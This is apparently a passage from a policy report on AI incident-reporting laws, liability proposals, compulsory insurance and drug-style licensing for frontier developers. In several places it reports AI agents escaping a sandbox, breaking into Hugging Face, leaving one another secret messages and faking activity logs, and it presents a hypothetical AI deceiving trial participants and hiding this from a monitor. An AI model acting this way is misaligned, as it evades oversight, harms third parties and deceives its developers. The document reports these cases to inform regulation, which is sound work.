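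Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, first released a broad discussion draft of a federal AI law, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026). In July 2026 Obernolte introduced the narrower FRONTIER Act (2026), with Trahan among the sponsors. It would allow penalties of $1 million per violation, and each day a violation continues would count separately. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the House referred the bill to committee the day after its text was finalised. If it does not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

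No company appears to have paid a penalty under any of these laws by December 2026. In February a watchdog group claimed that OpenAI had violated SB 53 with its model GPT-5.3-Codex, and OpenAI disputed the claim (Fortune, 2026). In August the chair of the California Assembly's privacy committee, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying" with the law (Mission Local, 2026).

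California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November 2026. His office's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses the company of misleading the public and knowingly testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. The state also calls OpenAI a public nuisance, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). None of these accusations depends on SB 53's list of reportable incidents.

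Older laws may also carry larger penalties than AI-specific ones. California's unfair competition law allows up to $2,500 per violation, and courts have sometimes counted violations by the number of victims. If a court did so, misleading a million people could bring penalties of up to $2.5 billion, or 2,500 times SB 53's maximum for one violation.

### The fines compared with revenue

Fortune reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of that year. That is about $185 million a day, or $128,000 a minute, so the company takes in the equivalent of SB 53's maximum fine in about eight minutes. The table applies each rule to an incident that a company of this size hides for a year. The last column assumes a 10% chance that the authorities find out.

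| Rule | Maximum penalty | Time to earn it | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1 million | 8 minutes | $100,000 |
| RAISE Act, repeat violation | $3 million | 23 minutes | $300,000 |
| FRONTIER Act, if it became law | About $362 million | 2 days | $36 million |
| EU AI Act, on 2025 turnover | About $168 million | 22 hours | $17 million |
| EU AI Act, on turnover at the 2026 rate | About $2 billion | 11 days | $200 million |

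The two EU rows differ because the fine depends on the previous year's turnover. Anthropic's revenue was $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025. At that rate, 3% of the full year's revenue would be $168 million, and by late 2026 the company was earning that much in less than a day. A percentage fine normally grows with the company, but it falls far behind when revenue grows twelvefold in a year.

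The 10% is a guess, because nobody knows how many incidents companies leave unreported. Some do become public later. For example, Mission Local describes a Reuters report linking OpenAI to a previously undisclosed incident in May, in which AI agents hijacked a German website.

Suppose that reporting an incident would cost a developer $20 million in lost customers and a delayed release. The $1 million fine under SB 53 would be too small to make reporting worthwhile, even if the state were certain to find out. Under the FRONTIER Act, a chance of discovery of about 6% would be enough, because the Act counts its $1 million penalty daily, which raises the possible total 362-fold.

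These are maximum penalties, and SB 53 ties the amount to the severity of the violation. But a company caught hiding an incident would also face bad publicity and probably other lawsuits, which could cost far more than the fine. SB 53 may therefore matter mainly because a proven violation would embarrass the company and help other plaintiffs.

A flat fine also affects companies very differently depending on their revenue. The FRONTIER Act's "large" developers include firms with as little as $50 million in revenue over three years, if they have spent at least $1 billion on AI development. One day's maximum penalty equals about three weeks of revenue for a firm at that minimum and about eight minutes of revenue for Anthropic.

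Amendments to SB 53 cut its maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's analysis of the bill. The original maximum would have equaled only 78 minutes of Anthropic's revenue, and with a 10% chance of discovery, the expected fine would have been $1 million. The amendments that narrowed what companies must report probably weakened the law more than the cut to the fine did.

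### What companies must report

Reporting duties are meant to make sanctions more certain by requiring companies to reveal what outsiders cannot see. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe California's SB 53 mainly as a way to generate evidence for later policy, with companies managing their own risks and the state checking their claims. They think California still needs to make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents.

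SB 53, in Counsel Stack's copy of the statute, gives a developer 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The table compares SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident, as summarised in Regulatory Oversight's *California charts the frontier with first law setting reporting and compliance requirements* (2025), with the definition in the July version of the FRONTIER Act.

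| Event | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that make it work | Only if death or injury results | Always |
| The developer loses control of a model | Only if death or injury results | Always |
| A model deceives its developer to evade controls | Only outside a test designed to provoke this, and only if it shows a materially greater catastrophic risk | Same |
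| A catastrophic risk causes harm | Always | Always |
| Usual deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after learning enough to reasonably believe it happened |

Both texts define a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, points out that three of the FRONTIER Act's four categories require no harm.

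The difference mattered within seven months of SB 53 taking effect. At a hearing on August 10, 2026, an official from the Office of Emergency Services said that the break-in at Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. Losing control of the models did not trigger the reporting requirement because nobody had died or been physically injured. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* (2026) reports that the law also excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running.

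That exclusion covers only tests designed to provoke deception, and OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking. More than two weeks after the official spoke, the research group METR reported that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, which looks much like deceiving the developer to evade its monitoring. An attorney general could try to argue that OpenAI should then have filed a report, but would have to show that the deception demonstrated a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

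The break-in would probably have counted as a loss of control under the FRONTIER Act. But the bill doesn't define that term, so a developer could argue that it had not lost control of a model it could shut down.

OpenAI disclosed the break-in voluntarily and controlled much of what others could find out about it. Mission Local reports that the outside investigators could study events only from June 26 to July 13, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked. The FRONTIER Act would instead require large developers to hire an independent auditor each year and give it all the records it reasonably needs to check whether they followed their frameworks.

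Under the bill, the developer would choose and pay its auditor, but the payment could not depend on the result, and neither side could own a stake in the other. The largest developers would also need continuing assessments from an organisation licensed by the Commerce Department. That organisation could lose its licence if a model it had approved turned out to be unsafe, but not if it had warned about the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. This gives the assessor its own reason to warn about problems, although an assessor with very few possible clients may hesitate to offend one of them.

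### Who learns of a report

Reports under SB 53 go to the Office of Emergency Services. The office or the attorney general may pass them to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or other state agencies after weighing the risks to trade secrets and security. CalMatters notes that even lawmakers may receive redacted versions. The public cannot obtain the reports through a records request, and this exemption has no end date. From 2027 the office must produce an annual summary of incidents that does not name the companies.

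The FRONTIER Act has similar limits. Companies would report confidentially to a new under secretary of commerce, and state attorneys general could ask to receive the reports. The first anonymous summary would be due by January 1, 2028. The bill would, however, make more information public by requiring developers to publish each audit report with redactions.

Confidentiality probably makes companies more willing to report, but it removes much of the deterrent effect that reports could have. OSHA's press releases improved safety at neighbouring workplaces because they named the employer and described the violations. An anonymous annual count does not tell customers which companies to avoid, and it gives employees at other companies little to discuss. It also does little for victims. A records exemption does not by itself stop a court from ordering a company to hand over its files, but victims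 who never hear of an incident will not request them.

### Protection for whistleblowers

Employees are probably the most likely to know about an incident their company has not reported. SB 53 forbids large developers to retaliate against certain staff who raise concerns about catastrophic risk, and requires these developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. A worker who suffers retaliation can sue, but Regulatory Oversight says the relief is limited to court orders and attorneys' fees. A court might order the company to rehire a dismissed engineer, but the engineer could not use SB 53 to recover, say, $2 million in lost shares. California's general whistleblower law allows damages and may help if the engineer reported a suspected crime or breach of regulations.

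The amendments to SB 53 also removed contractors from its whistleblower protections, according to the Assembly committee's analysis. This is a serious gap because outside testers and security firms can be among the first to see a problem. The EU's whistleblower directive, which now covers breaches of the AI Act, protects both contractors and employees and requires member states to provide full compensation.

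The *Section-by-Section Summary* of the FRONTIER Act from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists no section on whistleblowers. The bill would stop states from imposing new obligations on developers about catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, and the summary names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. Generally applicable state laws would remain in place, but it isn't clear whether SB 53's whistleblower rules would survive. The bill would thus set a much larger national fine for failing to report, but it might weaken protection for people who could reveal such failures.

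### Harms outside the definitions

SB 53 would not require developers to report any of the chatbot deaths in the lawsuits merely because a chatbot encouraged the victim. The developer did not lose control of the model in the ordinary sense, and one death is far below the law's catastrophic threshold. Wrongly rejecting a million job applicants would not be reportable either. The law also does not cover companies that only deploy AI, or models trained with less than 10²⁶ computing operations.

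The EU definition of a serious incident is much broader. It includes an AI failure that directly or indirectly leads to a single death, serious damage to property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, such as anti-discrimination laws. Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report such incidents without undue delay. A suicide linked to a chatbot could fall within this definition, although the company might deny that its system malfunctioned or led to the death.

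Even the imagined blackout, which kills several thousand people, might fall outside the American definitions. The FRONTIER Act excludes risks from information that a user could find in substantially similar form elsewhere, and the model had mostly explained technical manuals and corrected some code. The developer's reporting deadline also would not begin until it had connected the attack with a model it withdrew years earlier.

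### Incidents a company should have known about

In November 2026 Trahan proposed revisions to the FRONTIER Act that would require developers to also report near misses and incidents they should have known about. The second change addresses a weakness in SB 53 and the July bill, which both start the reporting deadline when the company learns of an incident. The July bill is slightly stricter because a company cannot wait until it is certain, but under either, a company that never looks at its records may never have to report anything.

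Anthropic's searches of its old transcripts illustrate the problem. If the incidents it found had been reportable, finding them would have obliged Anthropic to report them, while a rival that never searched would have had no such duty. This is the same incentive not to monitor as in the economic models, except that the burden comes from a regulator instead of plaintiffs.

Suppose monitoring costs a developer $5 million a year and reveals four reportable incidents, each costing $3 million to investigate and report, for a total of $17 million. Without monitoring, each incident has a 10% chance of surfacing a year later. The table compares the expected costs of not monitoring.

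| Rule | Expected cost of not monitoring | Does monitoring save money? |
|---|---|---|
| Duty starts when the company knows | $1.2 million | No |
| Duty starts when it should have known, with a single $1 million fine | $1.6 million | No |
| Duty starts when it should have known, with $1 million a day | About $146 million | Yes |

The first row includes only the cost of handling the incidents that surface, and the other rows add the fines. A "should have known" rule would therefore have little effect if a state added it to SB 53 without other changes, but it could have a large effect in a law with daily penalties.

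It would also be harder to enforce. A court would have to decide what a reasonable developer would have noticed, and the techniques are so new that there is little common practice to use as a benchmark. One of Anthropic's newer monitors would have missed the company's most serious case. Judges who know how an incident turned out may overestimate how easy it was to spot.

The rule could even discourage a company from reporting incidents it finds late. In August, Anthropic discovered an incident that had happened in January. If a law like this had applied, and a court had decided that the company should have noticed the incident at once, reporting it could have exposed Anthropic to daily penalties totaling about $200 million. Staying silent would have risked a larger penalty, but Anthropic would have had only a small chance of having to pay it. Lower penalties for companies that come forward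 late, as in the models of self-reporting, would reduce this problem, but they would have to stay high enough that companies could not save money by delaying their search for incidents.

It is also hard to decide which near misses companies should have to report. SB 53's injury requirement would exclude the malicious code that an AI agent submitted during the UK government's test, because the code did no known harm. A near-miss rule should cover a case like that, but it might also cover many of the 698 cases of apparent misbehaviour that researchers found on X. Most of those were minor, and an agency with a small staff could miss the important reports among them.

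Regulators of rare disasters most need reports of near misses, because a company might have several in a year. An inspector's questions after each one would give managers the frequent, small consequences that people learn from.

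## Legal proposals to make liability work for rare AI harms

After a near miss, a regulator can ask questions, and a court could also make the company pay. The most ambitious proposal for fixing liability would make a company that causes a small accident pay for the catastrophe that could have resulted. Other proposals would help victims prove their cases or make companies pay sooner.

### Paying for a catastrophe before it happens

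After a disaster large enough to bankrupt the developer or shut down the courts, nobody can collect full damages. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, would therefore have courts collect earlier, by adding punitive damages in cases where the company can still pay. In its simplest form the rule is

punitive damages per victim = q × H ÷ n

where q is the chance that using the system would have caused a catastrophe too large to insure, H is the average harm from such a catastrophe, and n is the number of victims who sue.

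Weil imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial of a risky drug. It can't recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and coerces some participants and hides this from its human overseers and a weaker AI system that monitors it. The drug harms 100 participants, who lose $100,000 each. If a jury finds that deploying the system also carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, the expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, so each of the 100 participants would receive $20 million on top of the $100,000. Unlike a damages multiplier, which makes up for victims who never reach court, this award charges the company for the risk of a harm that never happened.

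The award covers the whole risk only if every such deployment causes a smaller accident that ends in a judgment. If only one in ten does, the developer's expected payment is $200 million per deployment for a $2 billion risk. A court could make up the difference by raising the award to $20 billion, which the $30 billion developer in the earlier examples could still pay. But if fewer than about one in 15 deployments led to a judgment, the award would have to exceed everything the company owns.

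Weil accepts that the method works badly if developers expect few warning events, though he sees no strong reason to think they will be rare. The near misses of July 2026 suggest another problem, that nobody may be willing or able to sue after a warning event. Hugging Face suffered a real break-in, but its chief executive thanked OpenAI. The malicious code from the UK government's test did no known harm, so nobody had a loss to sue over. A share of $2 billion might have persuaded Hugging Face to sue, but the prospect of paying that sum would also have given OpenAI a much stronger reason to keep its role quiet.

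Weil writes that the proposal could also fail if a company prevented the small accidents without making a catastrophe less likely. The developer in Weil's example could bar its models from recruiting patients without reducing their tendency to deceive overseers.

A tenfold error in the jury's estimate of the chance of catastrophe would change the award tenfold. If the jury put the chance at 0.02% instead of 0.2%, the award would fall to $200 million, and at 2% it would rise to $20 billion. Weil replies that every policy for reducing AI risk depends on such an estimate, at least implicitly, and that a jury knows more than a regulator did because it has seen how the system failed. The point about knowledge is fair, but a regulator doesn't need as precise an estimate, since it can require a test after deciding only that a risk is serious.

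The proposal also lacks a clear precedent. Courts usually require egregious conduct before awarding punitive damages, and the Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards above a single-digit multiple of compensation would satisfy the Constitution's due process clause. In the clinical trial example, punitive damages are 200 times the compensation. Weil argues that state courts can drop the conduct requirement, but that legislation would be better because it could announce the rule before the first accident. A state law could not override the constitutional limit, however.

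In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) raises the same constitutional problem and adds that the awards would give companies an unreliable signal. A developer that cannot predict what a jury will decide may conclude that it is safer to spend money on lawyers than on safeguards.

### Making rivals or the government cover the loss

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that when one developer causes a harm too large for it to pay for, the other leading developers cover the rest. Each developer's share would depend on a formula for its riskiness, using figures such as computing power, model size and AI revenue. American insurers already do something similar through state funds that protect the customers of a failed insurer.

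If the $30 billion developer caused $125 billion of damage, about the cost of Hurricane Katrina, its rivals would owe the remaining $95 billion, and one with a 10% share would owe $9.5 billion. If the yearly chance of such an accident is 1%, that rival faces an expected cost of $95 million a year and would gain from spending up to that amount on prevention. With the earlier assumptions of a 30% chance of liability and an eight-year wait, the figure falls to about $11.5 million. Friedman acknowledges that the scheme has little effect if courts rarely find the first company liable.

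The company that takes the risk still loses at most $30 billion, so any extra deterrence must come from its rivals. Friedman expects them to monitor one another, share safety tools and agree on common practices, perhaps with an exemption from antitrust law. But a rival would have needed access to OpenAI's records to see the signs of trouble there in the weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face.

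The nuclear industry has tried a version of this. Since 1975, American law has required every reactor operator to contribute after a major accident at someone else's plant. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, points out that the operators set up an effective safety body only after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. That body now inspects plants and relies mostly on peer pressure, which is encouraging for Friedman's idea. However, when the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer and damaging information began to emerge, other plant owners pressed them to settle. Companies that share the cost of an accident may therefore also want to hide its causes.

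Even the whole industry could not pay for the worst cases. Friedman cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion. Trout's 2024 paper therefore proposes that the government insure such risks and charge developers a fee in advance for each training run above a threshold of computing power. As with Shavell's tax on risk, the government could collect this fee without an accident, a plaintiff or proof of causation.

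To set the fee, the government would survey experts, including the developers, using a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert gives an estimate and predicts what the others will say. The method pays most for answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted. For example, if 30% of the experts say that a risk is above 1%, but the group expected only 15% to say so, those 30% earn a bonus. In theory, an expert does best by answering honestly as long as most others do. Trout would ignore a developer's own answers when setting that developer's fee, and would fine respondents who colluded.

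The method can reward honesty, but honest estimates can still be wrong because nobody knows the true risk. Friedman cites a 2023 survey of more than 2,500 AI experts. Their median estimate of the chance that AI causes an extinction-level event was 5%, and one in ten put it at 25% or higher. They were estimating the risk from AI in general, not from a single training run, but a fee based on opinions that vary this much could easily be wrong by a factor of five. A fee formula could also be too crude to reward care. Trout notes that the government's old fees for nuclear plants depended only on their maximum power, so an operator could not lower them by running its plant more safely.

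### Proving that the developer was at fault

Most victims will never win damages, because they can't show what the developer did wrong. Strict liability removes the need to prove fault. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, published a model bill in July 2026 that would apply strict liability to catastrophes.

The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) defines a catastrophe as at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. Harms can be added up from one event or over any 12-month period, so a series of deaths linked to one chatbot might qualify even though no single death would. The bill covers only developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers could not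 argue in their defense that a model had acted on its own, or use contracts to pass the cost to business customers.

The bill would help only some victims of the imagined blackout. Victims would not have to prove negligence, but they would still have to show that the model caused the attack. If the developer had published the model's weights in 2027, its responsibility for what others did with them would have ended five years later, a year before the attack.

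Strict liability also works poorly when a company can't pay. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with $5 billion choosing among safety programs to prevent a $200 billion catastrophe. The first three columns below come from that example. The other columns add each program's cost to the expected cost of an accident, assuming for simplicity that a liable company always pays at once.

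| Safety program | Its cost | Chance of catastrophe | Total cost to society | Developer's cost, strict liability | Developer's cost, negligence, if the court expects the advanced program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4 billion | $100 million | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2.01 billion | $60 million | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1.05 billion | $75 million | $50 million |
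| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $400 million | $205 million | $200 million |

Under strict liability, the developer buys the basic program, although the comprehensive one would be far better for society. Under negligence, it buys the advanced program because doing so frees it from liability. But if the court expected the comprehensive program, the developer would go back to the basic one and risk being sued. Its average loss can never exceed 2% of $5 billion, or $100 million, so no liability rule can make it spend more than that. The Future of Life Institute's bill therefore uses strict liability for the harms where strict liability is weakest, at least against smaller developers, since a company worth $1 trillion could pay for a $1 billion accident hundreds of times over.

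Ramakrishnan prefers to reform negligence law so that when a model behaves in a clearly flawed way, for instance by encouraging a user to kill himself, the victim's family could take the case to a jury without further evidence that the developer was careless. In a stronger version, the developer would have to prove that it had been careful. Courts already allow a similar inference when an ordinary product malfunctions. The reform would also help plaintiffs who can't find expert witnesses, since many independent specialists used to work for the leading developers and may still own shares in them. It would mainly help in cases like the Raines', where a transcript records the model's behaviour.

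Weil and Ramakrishnan disagree about the limits of ordinary negligence law. Weil argues that courts cannot fault a company for failing to take a precaution that nobody has invented. Ramakrishnan replies that a company can be negligent simply for releasing the model, just as a drug company can be for selling a medicine too dangerous for anyone to use. Ramakrishnan found no case in which an AI developer had defended itself by arguing that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent.

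They also disagree about the side effects of strict liability. Suppose a developer releases a model that finds security flaws, and defenders use it to prevent more damage than attackers cause with it. Under strict liability, the developer pays for the attacks but gets nothing for those that defenders stopped, so it may keep a useful model off the market. Weil would subsidize the benefits directly and still charge the developer for the harm. That is sound in principle, but the government would have to measure the benefits, which is about as difficult as measuring the risks.

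### Proving that the model caused the harm

Van der Merwe and colleagues suggest that legislatures could change who has to prove what and require developers to investigate and document risks. One way to change who has to prove what is a presumption of causation, under which a court assumes that the product caused the harm unless the company shows otherwise. The EU's revised product liability directive covers software and lets courts presume causation in some cases, such as when technical complexity makes it excessively hard to prove. The directive applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026.

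A presumption of causation helps only if the missing evidence would have favoured the victim. In the earlier hospital example, an AI triage system causes 60 of 160 missed diagnoses, and nobody can tell which. If the developer has to disprove causation, it can point out that each missed diagnosis had a 62.5% chance of happening anyway. It would win all 160 cases, just as it did under the ordinary rule. Making it pay for the 60 would require proportional liability.

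A presumption is easier to justify when the company controls the evidence about one person. If the developer deleted a chat log, a court could presume that the log would have supported the family's claim, much as Porat and Stein propose.

A separate logging duty would have to specify how long the records must be kept. Lawyers investigating the blackout would need logs at least six years old, but keeping every private conversation for that long would give hackers a tempting target. The duty also couldn't cover a model that someone runs on their own computer. And keeping records doesn't ensure that anyone notices harm, as Anthropic's late discovery of its own incidents showed.

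In October 2026, a US House Democrat released draft legislation that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. How much such a law could deter developers depends on the other steps a victim must complete to be paid. Suppose it raised the chance of proving a $10 million claim from 50% to 90%. If each of the other four steps has a 90% chance of success, the developer's expected payment rises by about $2.6 million. If each has a 50% chance, it rises by only $250,000. Easier suits would therefore help families with a transcript far more than people who never learn that an AI system harmed them.

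### Compulsory insurance

Weil would require developers to carry more liability insurance as their models' dangerous capabilities increase. Developers would pay premiums every year, even if damages took years to arrive. A developer that could neither buy a policy nor raise enough capital to cover the risk itself could not deploy the model, so insurers would act something like private licensing authorities. Texas required oil drillers to post bonds, which drove out many small firms and cut violations. This suggests that such a rule can work when insurers know how to judge the risk.

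Whether insurance makes a company safer depends on how well the insurer checks its precautions. Trout, who works for a company that sells AI insurance, reviewed what leads insurers to check well. They put more effort into a few large customers than into many small ones, because each inspection costs money. They do better when they specialize in one industry, and best when their customers own them (a mutual). Large policies against catastrophes also help, because the insurer can't wait until accidents happen to work out what to charge.

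In research on pollution insurance, cover for frequent, minor pollution sometimes made companies more careless or had little effect, while cover for major spills and leaking storage tanks appeared to reduce harm. American nuclear insurers keep engineers on staff, inspect plants and adjust premiums based on what they find. But operators already had liability insurance from an investor-owned insurer when the Three Mile Island accident happened.

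Trout proposes requiring only the leading AI developers to buy insurance, and only for named catastrophes. Each would need at least about $2 billion of cover from a highly rated insurer. They could not use an insurer they own, as Google and Microsoft otherwise might. Trout thinks a broader rule requiring many companies to carry about $100 million of cover would do little, because insurers would compete for customers and wait for loss data.

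Insurers are unlikely to offer such large policies voluntarily. Insurers who spoke to Trout suggested that a few companies might cover several hundred million dollars for a yearly premium of 6% to 10% of the limit, and Trout expects the market to fail for coverage much above $500 million. Trout would encourage the developers to form a mutual insurer and threaten to make insurers cover them jointly if they refused. Even at 10%, a $2 billion policy would cost $200 million a year, about one day of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter 2026 rate.

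The main weakness of compulsory insurance is that premiums reflect what the insurer expects courts to make it pay, not the full harm. In the example of the $40 million safeguard, the company is liable for only 30% of its accidents. The safeguard cuts the yearly chance of an accident by one percentage point, so it saves the insurer an expected $6 million on a $2 billion policy (1% × $2 billion × 30%). Even if the insurer passed all of that on as a lower premium, the saving would not cover the cost of the safeguard. Compulsory insurance can guarantee that some money is available and remind executives of the risk every year, but it can't make up for harms that nobody traces.

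An insurer may also find it cheaper to fight claims than to prevent accidents. Trout cites research on cyber insurance which found that insurers hire lawyers who keep damaging information hidden after a breach. This is a reason to combine compulsory insurance with clear, strict liability, which leaves lawyers less to argue about. Under a negligence rule, a single insurer for the whole industry would have a reason to keep safety standards low, because courts judge each company against common practice.

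Insurers are poorly suited to covering harms that surface after many years. By the time a claim arrives, the customer may no longer exist, so the insurer may be unable to raise its premium. Managers may also sell such policies too cheaply and leave the losses to their successors. Insurers also can't cover the largest disasters. Trout puts the practical limit for one company at about $20 billion, or 2% of the damage in Weil's $1 trillion catastrophe.

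The current insurance market is far from what Trout recommends. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, report that most of insurers' exposure to AI agents comes from ordinary policies that neither mention nor price it. Some insurers have begun to exclude AI altogether. Three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, so one faulty model could produce claims from thousands of customers at once. Trout and colleagues think insurers could offer cover in the billions by 2030 if they share data and agree on standards. They expect that covering catastrophes will require a mutual insurer, special bonds sold to investors, or government support.

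### Making executives pay

Ramakrishnan suggests several laws that would apply directly to executives, including those who plan to leave before a verdict. In one, directors and officers would be personally liable for a catastrophe if the company had not hired competent, independent outsiders to investigate that kind of risk. In another, they would be liable if the company had skipped a precaution that a comparable developer was using and that would plausibly have prevented the disaster.

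Neither law would raise much money for victims, since no executive can pay for a catastrophe. But an executive can avoid the threat by acting this year, for example by hiring an auditor. A court would also find it far easier to check whether the company had hired one than to judge the company's overall care. The second law would encourage weaker developers to copy the best ones, but it would do nothing if every developer lacked the same safeguard.

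Insurance could undo much of the deterrent effect of making executives personally liable. Companies commonly buy policies that pay for claims against their directors, and Trout cites research finding that these insurers do little to prevent misconduct. A law on executive liability would therefore need to limit how much of an executive's costs the insurer or the company could pay.

Personal liability could also make executives afraid to learn about risks, because a warning in their inbox would be evidence that they knew. Ramakrishnan's first law reduces that danger by penalizing failure to investigate.

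### Should liability come first?

Van der Merwe and colleagues give liability a supporting role in AI policy, while Weil would make it central and use other measures to cover what it misses. Ramakrishnan, one of van der Merwe's co-authors, wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* in September 2024 that tort law was a better starting point than detailed rules, partly because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet emerged. By 2026 Ramakrishnan had concluded that these capabilities were emerging and that pre-release rules were urgent.

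Ramakrishnan's main argument is that liability discourages developers from learning about their own models, since a study that finds a danger can later support punitive damages. Makers of other hazardous products have the same incentive, but regulators can often force them to run tests. Ignorance does more harm with AI, because most of the people who could discover the risks work for the developers. Strict liability would not solve the problem, since juries would still award higher damages against a company that knew of the danger.

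Weil's punitive damages could further discourage developers from studying their own risks. If a developer's memo estimated a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, plaintiffs could use it to claim $2 billion. Developers might then run such studies only when they expected reassuring results. Courts could counter this by presuming a high risk whenever a developer had no credible study of its own, but they would then have to decide which studies were credible.

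There is little evidence on whether companies investigate less because they fear lawsuits. Two months after the Raines sued, OpenAI published an estimate of how many of its users show signs of suicidal planning. Anthropic searched hundreds of millions of old transcripts and disclosed that its models had broken into real systems. So the fear of lawsuits does not stop all investigation, but nobody can count the studies that companies decided not to run. OpenAI barred its outside investigators from examining how well its safeguards had worked, as a company worried about lawsuits might.

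Weil's position also depends on the claim that serious risks will usually reveal themselves through smaller accidents that lead to lawsuits. The events of summer 2026 support the first part of this claim better than the second, since there were warnings but the injured organizations did not sue. States later cited the Hugging Face break-in in their suits, so public plaintiffs might sue when the injured organizations do not.

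The other claim is that companies will respond to the expected cost of liability by looking for new safeguards. Studies of medical malpractice offer little support for this, but insured doctors are a poor guide to how a developer that pays its own damages would behave. The Texas drillers responded when they had to buy insurance in advance. This supports Weil's insurance requirement more than his punitive damages, because the drillers had to pay before any accident happened.

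The case for regulation first also depends on officials being able to tell a dangerous model from a safe one before its release. Weil doubts they can, because nobody yet knows how to make very capable systems reliably safe, and he thinks no rules short of a ban on the most capable models could ensure safety. But the insurers in his proposal would face the same difficulty when setting a price. If they can't judge a model either, they will refuse to cover it or guess at a price, and a developer that can't get cover may not deploy. Both approaches would then need someone outside the company who can examine a model before its release.

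## Evidence on licensing and approval before release

Licensing requires a company to pass an outside examination before it can serve customers. Drug makers, aircraft manufacturers and reactor operators have faced this requirement for decades, so their industries provide some evidence of its benefits and drawbacks. AI companies so far face only partial versions of it.

### What refusal changes

If a licensing authority finds a problem with a model, the developer cannot sell it and starts losing revenue at once. Unlike a lawsuit, this sanction does not require anyone to suffer an injury, trace it to a company or prove anything in court. It also stops companies that have no assets to pay damages. The executives who cut corners will probably still be in their jobs when the application fails.

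Under liability, the developer did not buy the $40 million safeguard because it expected to save only about $12 million by doing so. Suppose it now needs a licence, and a refusal would cost it $200 million in delayed profit, after which it would have to buy the safeguard anyway. The expected cost of skipping the safeguard is then $240 million multiplied by the chance that the authority notices it is missing. The developer will buy the safeguard if it thinks that chance is above about 17%.

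Licensing can also prevent harm without deterring anyone, much as prison prevents crimes by confining people. A developer that honestly underestimates its model's danger ignores the threat of lawsuits, but it still cannot release the model if the licensing authority refuses approval.

Licensing still depends on detection, but at an earlier stage. A company may release a model without applying, understate what it can do, or use it only inside the company. Officials would easily spot an unlicensed chatbot with millions of users, but not a model that never leaves the developer's own computers. They must also be able to recognise an unsafe model when they examine it. If they would notice a missing safeguard only 10% of the time, skipping it costs the developer an expected $24 million, and the developer skips it. Approval addresses two of Shavell's four considerations, limited assets and the chance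 of escaping suit, but it relies heavily on what the authority knows and costs money even when nothing goes wrong.

### Medicines

In 1960 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), declined to approve thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Europe, because the manufacturer had not shown that the drug was safe. Thalidomide caused severe malformations in roughly 10,000 babies worldwide but only about 17 in the United States. Lawsuits would have come after the births, too late to protect American families.

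In 1962 Congress began requiring companies to prove that a new drug works, as well as that it is safe. The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that the number of new drugs fell from more than 40 a year to about 16, with no clear fall in the share that were ineffective. Some of the decline probably had other causes, because the productivity of drug research also fell in Britain, though not as much.

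A later change in the law let researchers compare more directly the years of life saved and lost. Since 1992 drug companies have paid fees that let the FDA hire more reviewers, and in return the agency aims to decide by set deadlines. Tomas Philipson, Ernst Berndt and colleagues estimated that earlier access to new drugs saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life. Assuming the worst about drugs that later left the market for safety reasons, they estimated that at most about 56,000 years of life were lost. By these estimates, the old delays caused the loss of more years of life than they saved.

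The study compared a faster review with a slower one, and companies still had to run the trials, so it does not show that patients would be better off without approval. Speed also seems to have reduced safety. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found in 2008 that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems afterwards, although FDA staff disputed some of the data.

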